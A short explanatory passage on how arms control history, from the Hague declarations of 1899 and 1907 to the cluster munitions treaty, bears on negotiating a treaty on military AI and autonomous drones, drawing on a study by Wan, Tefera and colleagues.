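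The Geneva talks require the consent of all 128 parties, so a single refusal can block a treaty, much as one refusal cancelled the conditional votes of 1899. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues propose that willing states negotiate elsewhere and decide by vote, as the sponsors of the cluster munitions treaty did. They also found that nearly 40 per cent of the arms control agreements they studied had no oversight; the three Hague declarations had none either.

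The 1907 balloon declaration is a discouraging precedent for a treaty that goes ahead without unwilling states. The leading air powers did not join, and the declaration never applied between enemies in the First World War. Wan and colleagues argue that such a treaty can still damage the reputation of states that use the weapon. Britain's decision to give up the dum-dum bullet supports their argument, though Britain had an ordinary bullet to go back to. An army that relied on autonomous drones might have no such substitute.
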